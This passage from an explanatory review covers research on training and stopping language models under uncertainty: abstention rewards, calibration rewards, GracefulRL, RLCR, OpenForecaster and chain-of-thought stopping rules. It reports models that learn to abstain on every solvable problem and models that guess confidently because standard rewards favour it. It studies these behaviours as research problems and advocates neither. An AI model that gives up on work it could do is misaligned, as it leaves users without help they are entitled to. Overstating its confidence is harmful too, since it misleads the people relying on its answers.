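| No reachable source has the answer | Several working sources cover the painter but not the birthplace | Name the sources searched and suggest who might know |
| No evidence exists | A reason to think so, such as a historian's report that the parish records burned | Explain this and give a probability for each city |

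A failed search is evidence that a record is missing only if the search would have had a chance of finding it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an online record exists, and that each search would find an existing record 30% of the time. If the searches are independent, the chance that a record exists after five failures is

0.5 × 0.7⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 14%

If the search tool is broken, no search can find the record, so the figure stays at 50% however many times the agent tries. The agent can often test whether the tool works by running a query whose answer it already knows, such as one about a famous painter from the same city.

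The experiments by Zhang and colleagues mainly test whether models can recognize that a source has failed. In one version, the agents also had a slower backup search that worked. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 17%. Llama's success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main search worked. Qwen3-32B may therefore have kept searching in the earlier tests partly because it had no other source to try.

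Chandradevan and colleagues test a limited form of the second conclusion, since the answers were missing from the only index their agents could search. But the tool's message suggested that conclusion, so the experiment mostly measured whether agents acted on it. The other study comes closer to making agents reach the conclusion themselves, because it used on-topic paragraphs that didn't contain the answers.

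Xie and colleagues' questions with unknown answers bear on the third conclusion. For example, a model asked who won the 2030 World Cup can recognise from the date alone that nobody knows. None of these experiments tests whether an agent can infer from its searches that evidence about an ordinary past event has disappeared. After five failed searches for the painter, an agent usually has grounds to say that it found no record in the sources it searched, but not that no record survives.

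## Training models to keep doubt and to stop

Search-R1 almost never abstained when its search tool refused a query, and its training had never rewarded abstaining. Most reasoning models learn from a similar reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so a guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better policy at any confidence above zero.

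Suppose a model writes 32 replies to a hard question: 30 abstentions, one wrong guess and one lucky guess. If the correct reply earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 1/32, or about 0.03. Training that strengthens replies scoring above the group's average, as in the SURE experiments, strengthens the lucky guess, which scores 0.97 above it. The abstentions and the wrong guess each score 0.03 below the average, so training makes guessing more common and discourages abstention as much as error.

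### Penalising wrong answers

In the earlier scoring example, a penalty of 3 points made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t) points, where t is the chosen confidence threshold. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, so an answer with probability p of being right scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the average score is 4p − 3.

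| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, errors lose 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can answer more readily in a quiz than in a clinic. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate test of false answers would do little while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

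One objection is that the penalty leads a model to abstain at the right times only if its confidence matches its accuracy. At t = 0.75, a model that is right 60% of the time but 95% confident would still answer, and would lose 0.6 points per question on average. A threshold also discards information. At the same threshold, a model with a sound 55% forecast for an election should abstain, even though the user wanted the forecast.

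Stating the rule may not be enough either. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 12 open reasoning models to answer only if they were confident and otherwise to say "I am not sure". Abstention rose from 0.5% to 12.2% on one set of unanswerable mathematics questions but hardly changed on the other three. The prompt mentioned no penalty, and the more detailed system prompt in AbstentionBench worked better, so the result is stronger evidence against a brief instruction than against the scoring rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that rewarding appropriate abstentions during training made them more common, which suggests that incentives matter. But their reward relied on labels showing which questions were unanswerable, which Kalai and colleagues' scoring does not need.

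### Training with a reward for abstaining

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues tested a reward that needs no such labels. Success earns 1, a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earns c, and an error earns 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring on a different scale. With t = 0.75, their scoring gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for an error. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, so c corresponds to t.

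Standard training with this reward often failed. In a maze where a small network could either look for the goal or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach, a fallback reward of 0.3 or more made it stop looking for the goal. With a reward of 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned to abstain on every mathematics problem when c was 0.4.

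The maze network initially reached the goal about 20% of the time, so taking a fallback worth 0.3 was better than trying. But a network that stops trying also stops improving, so a threshold that suits a finished model can be too high for one that is still learning. Arora and colleagues prove that stopping is hard to reverse, because the training signal shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes almost certain.

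Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

Taking the logarithm of the success rate makes a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% count as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, so rare successes still strongly affect training.

The GracefulRL objective also changes when a model should ideally answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, it should never answer if p is below the threshold. The GracefulRL objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, it would answer a quarter of the time, and 20% of all its replies to that problem, counting abstentions, would be wrong.

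#### What the model gained and lost

The researchers trained one model for five levels of caution, each set by a sentence in the prompt such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a school mathematics competition, the most careful setting of Qwen3-4B-Base cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%. The share of problems it solved was 3.1 percentage points lower than with training on right answers alone.

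Assuming the model without a fallback reward answered every problem, it solved about 21% of them, while the careful setting solved about 18%, or about one-seventh fewer. About a third of the answers the careful setting gave were wrong. A model that answered only when it was at least 80% likely to be right would have been wrong less often, but the objective for c = 0.8 allows some guessing.

Caution also improved success in Minesweeper. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to clear a board without revealing a mine, and running out of turns without revealing one counted as a fallback.

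| Fallback reward | Cleared the board | Made an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves left boards that were easier to finish. But they had chosen only boards that a player could clear by logic alone. Every maze also had a reachable goal, and the math training problems had answers. The models could therefore learn that they were unable to solve a task, but they had no examples of tasks that were impossible to solve.

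The model's written reasons fit this. On one problem about drawing marbles, its algebra led to a contradiction. It wrote that it had probably made a mistake or needed another method, and answered "I don't know". That was a sensible response to its own failure and didn't imply that the problem had no solution.

Arora and colleagues also tried the mathematics model on a sample of AbstentionBench. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. This is weak evidence that the model recognised unanswerable questions, because 44.7% of the sampled questions were unanswerable and a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the pooled sample. The researchers note that their model abstains both on questions with no answer and on questions too hard for it, and that the benchmark does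 not separate the two.

### Rewarding an honest probability

An abstention doesn't show whether the model's best answer had a 5% or a 70% chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state that chance. Their method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

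reward = correct − (correct − q)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns an average of 0.49, while reporting 100% earns 0.40 and reporting 50% earns 0.45. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

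Damani and colleagues report that RLCR greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. When Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME peaked at around step 400 and then fell while its Brier score kept improving. In another run, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base used only three confidence values: 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Arora and colleagues were using RLCR as a comparison for their own method, but such a fall in accuracy is possible with RLCR because a model can increase its reward by improving its calibration as well as its answers.

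The reward also gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, while writing "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. When Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on this reward in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. They then added an extra point for a right answer, which raises the average reward for the honest 10% guess to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence q, so the best q is still p, the chance of being right. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved.

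Whether that is progress depends on what the user needs. A forecaster who names the most likely winner and gives her a 10% chance is more useful than one who declines to answer, but a user who asks for a drug dose may prefer "Unknown" to a low-confidence guess.

### Training on the spread of a model's own answers

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it is a noisy guide to a probability. If a model is wrong on 30% of its attempts at a question, an outcome-based reward uses a 0 or a 1 each time and never 0.3. In March 2026, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, proposed a smoother target:

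1. Have the model answer each question several times, and calculate an entropy from how similar the answers are in meaning.
2. Convert the entropy into a probability of error with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers.
3. Show the model one answer, ask how likely it is to be wrong, and reward an estimate that is close to this probability.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained the same model on the Brier score alone, with the answers fixed in advance. This isolates the effect of the training target, but it does not fully test RLCR, which trains answers and confidence together.

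| Training | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, school mathematics | AUROC, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| None, with chain of thought | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier score | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Both methods trained models only on factual questions, so the mathematics results show how well the training transfers. The model trained on the Brier score still ranked its mathematics answers better than the untrained model did, but its probabilities were no better calibrated. The model trained on the entropy target had much lower calibration error on both kinds of question. It ranked its answers about as well as before, so it had learned a better scale for its confidence without getting better at spotting its errors.

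The target also has the weaknesses of semantic entropy. The target would be similar for the questions about the Civil War, *The Office* and the minor painter. A false answer that the model always repeats also gets the same target as a true answer that it always repeats.

### Training on reasoning and self-assessment together

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of overconfidence. The established method STaR repeatedly trains a model on its own successful reasoning, so the model sees few examples of reasoning it should distrust. EpiCaR trains the model to solve problems and to judge whether its solutions are right. Yeom and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than standard methods for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, particularly those with at least 3 billion parameters. The improvement carried over to other mathematics problems and to programming.

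The self-assessments also make repeated sampling more efficient. Suppose six replies give the answer 12 with 30% confidence each, and four give 15 with 80% confidence each. A majority vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by confidence picks 15, by 3.2 to 1.8. With this weighting, ten samples from EpiCaR matched a majority vote over 30 samples from STaR. This is good evidence that the confidence figures help identify correct answers, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

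### Training on events that had not happened

In December 2025, Chandak and colleagues released OpenForecaster, a model trained on questions whose answers were not yet known when its original training ended. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. More than 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained their own answer, so the researchers rewrote or removed them. Without that step, training made the model worse at forecasting.

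They then trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability, with the extra point for being right. Each training prompt included zero to five news passages published at least a month before the question resolved. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, although some larger models were more accurate. Its calibration also improved on factual, scientific and general exam questions. Training on accuracy alone made the forecasts worse than if the model had given every answer zero confidence.

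Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". That could discard good forecasts. If twenty companies are almost equally likely to win a contract, 8% may be the highest confidence anyone can justify in the leading one, and a list of the main candidates would be more useful than an abstention.

### Does the training teach that a doubt is irresolvable?

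RLCR, the entropy target and EpiCaR train a model to state its confidence more accurately. They can lower its confidence in both the painter's birthplace and an election winner to 55%. But they don't train it to recognize that a search could settle the birthplace, while the election winner can't be known until the result is in. GracefulRL trains a model to give up, but "I don't know" can mean either that the model lacks a technique or that no technique exists.

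OpenForecaster comes closest, because reasoning could not have settled its training questions. The model had to learn how much doubt should remain after it had considered different amounts of evidence. But nearly all its questions were of this kind, so its reward never depended on telling a future event from a forgotten fact. It could become a good forecaster without learning to make that distinction.

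To make the reward depend on it, training could use the test suggested earlier for unanswerable questions, which varies whether the model can search. Training could also pair a question about yesterday's match with one about next month's and deduct points for each search, but none of these methods does so.

### Stopping rules for a chain of thought

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program end its reasoning, much as the harness made search agents answer after five useless results. The program has to handle three situations: the model has solved the problem, the model is stuck on a solvable problem, or the problem is unsolvable as stated.

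#### Counting expressions of doubt

Xie and colleagues' method, from July 2026, counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details" in a model's chain of thought. They compiled a list of 102 phrases by comparing chains for 400 school mathematics problems with chains for the same problems with information removed. The method needs only the text of the chain, so it can work where a company hides the model's internals.

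Their main rule, called Maxwise, has three steps:

1. Collect chains for ordinary, answerable problems. In each chain, divide the number of doubt phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, at every 250 tokens, and record the highest value.
2. Sort these highest values and choose a threshold. With 99 chains and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest.
3. Stop a new chain as soon as its value exceeds the threshold.

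If the new chain comes from the same kind of problem, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 values at most 5% of the time. This guarantee fails if users' questions differ from the calibration problems, and it puts no lower limit on how many unanswerable questions the rule stops.

A second rule, Renewal, uses the average gap between doubt phrases. If ordinary chains contain one every 200 tokens, a new chain should have about five by token 1,000. The rule stops the chain when the count is far above what chance would explain. The calculation is approximate because doubt phrases don't occur independently.

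The researchers calibrated both rules on school mathematics and tested them on four sets of problems. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions stopped by mistake, then the share of unanswerable questions stopped.

| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chain | 4.5% / 32.2% | 0.6% / 8.6% | 20.7% / 61.5% | 12.9% / 39.9% |
| Doubt phrases, Maxwise | 5.4% / 70.9% | 5.5% / 48.7% | 3.2% / 73.4% | 2.6% / 75.3% |
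| Doubt phrases, Renewal | 3.8% / 69.8% | 2.9% / 46.8% | 1.1% / 71.2% | 0.8% / 66.4% |

The low rate of false stops on the harder MMLU and MiP sets suggests that the phrases indicate missing information and not just difficulty. A probe of the kind Liu and colleagues used to detect unanswerable questions was less selective. With Qwen3-14B on the MMLU problems, the probe stopped 95% of unanswerable questions but also 41% of answerable ones, while Maxwise stopped 86% and 6%.

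The rules did worst on UMWP, where many chains ended before the first check at 250 tokens. They also depend on the model writing down its doubt, so they have nothing to count if it assumes a ticket price of £12 without expressing any. All the unanswerable test questions were in mathematics or science, so it is unclear whether the phrases would also identify questions about unsolved research problems or future events.

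#### Detecting when reasoning levels off

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, tried to detect when further reasoning will no longer change the answer. They interrupted chains of thought at each step, made the model answer, and checked whether that answer matched its final one. They then trained a linear probe to predict this match from the model's internal activations. When the prediction passes a threshold, the program ends the chain. They set the threshold on separate problems so that the error rate should stay within a chosen limit on similar ones.

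The tests covered three open reasoning models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. The method cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy on problems like those in training, and by up to 20% on other sets. In one example, the model first reached the right answer at step 38, where the probe gave a 72% chance of a match. The figure fell to 48% while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 98% at step 41.

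The probe predicts agreement with the final answer, not correctness, so a model that settles on a wrong answer early and repeats it to the end would count as a success. Wu and colleagues chose this target partly because a model may be unable to solve some problems however long it reasons. A probe they trained to predict correctness was overconfident on a test that included such problems.

The agreement probe tended to cut short the chains for problems that the model failed even with its full budget. This saves computation, but the program ends those chains just as it ends successful ones, by asking for an answer. The user can't tell whether an answer stopped changing because the model solved the problem or because it had no other approaches to try.

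#### Stopping at a model's own limit

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, look for ways to detect problems that a particular model will not solve. They tested four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B, on competition mathematics. One signal is whether a reasoning chain contains more confident phrases, such as "So, no mistake", or more uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". Chains with more uncertain phrases always ended in a wrong answer, while those with more confident phrases ended in a right answer 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

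Their other signal is available before the model starts reasoning. A linear classifier read the model's activations at the last token of the question and predicted with 97–99% accuracy whether the model would solve it. When a signal predicts failure, the program has the model briefly outline a possible approach instead of writing a full solution. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced token use by 63–94% while largely preserving accuracy.

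They caution that the activations may partly reflect how difficult a question is. The four sets of problems they combined also differed in difficulty, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising which competition a problem came from. Every problem had an answer, so the signals can indicate only that a problem is too hard for this model with this budget, not that it is unsolvable. A larger model might solve it easily.

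#### Stopping when samples agree

A program can also ask the same question repeatedly and stop when one answer has a clear lead. Aggarwal and colleagues' Adaptive-Consistency (2023) does this with Bayes' rule. Consider only the two most common answers, and let θ be the leading answer's share of the replies that give either one. If every value of θ is equally likely at first, then after k replies that all agree, the probability that θ is above one half is

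1 − (1/2)^(k + 1)

This is 94% after three matching replies and 97% after four, so a program with a 95% threshold would stop at four. If one of the first five replies disagreed, the figure would be 89% and sampling would continue.

The calculation estimates which answer the model gives most often, which may not be the right one. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer otherwise. A majority vote is wrong 78% of the time with three samples and 95% of the time with fifteen. In this case, more sampling identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but it also makes the user more likely to receive an error.

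Each rule would therefore respond differently to the three situations:

| What the program monitors | Solved: the right answer recurs | Stuck: attempts at a solvable problem fail | Unsolvable: a number is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt phrases | Lets the model finish | Usually lets it continue | Stops if the model writes that something is missing |
| Levelling off | Stops and answers | Stops and answers if a wrong answer recurs | Stops and answers if the model keeps inventing the same number |
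| Signs of the model's limit | Lets the model finish | Stops and outlines an approach | Untested |
| Agreement among samples | Stops and answers | Stops if wrong answers agree, otherwise samples up to its limit | Stops if invented answers agree |

A developer could, for example, use doubt phrases to decide when to ask the user for a missing number and agreement among the model's replies to decide when to answer. This combination would still not work well for predicting an election. If the replies stayed split 55 to 45 between two parties, the sampling rule would require about 270 replies to identify with 95% confidence which party the model named more often. Those replies would measure the model's leaning without reducing the uncertainty about the election result.
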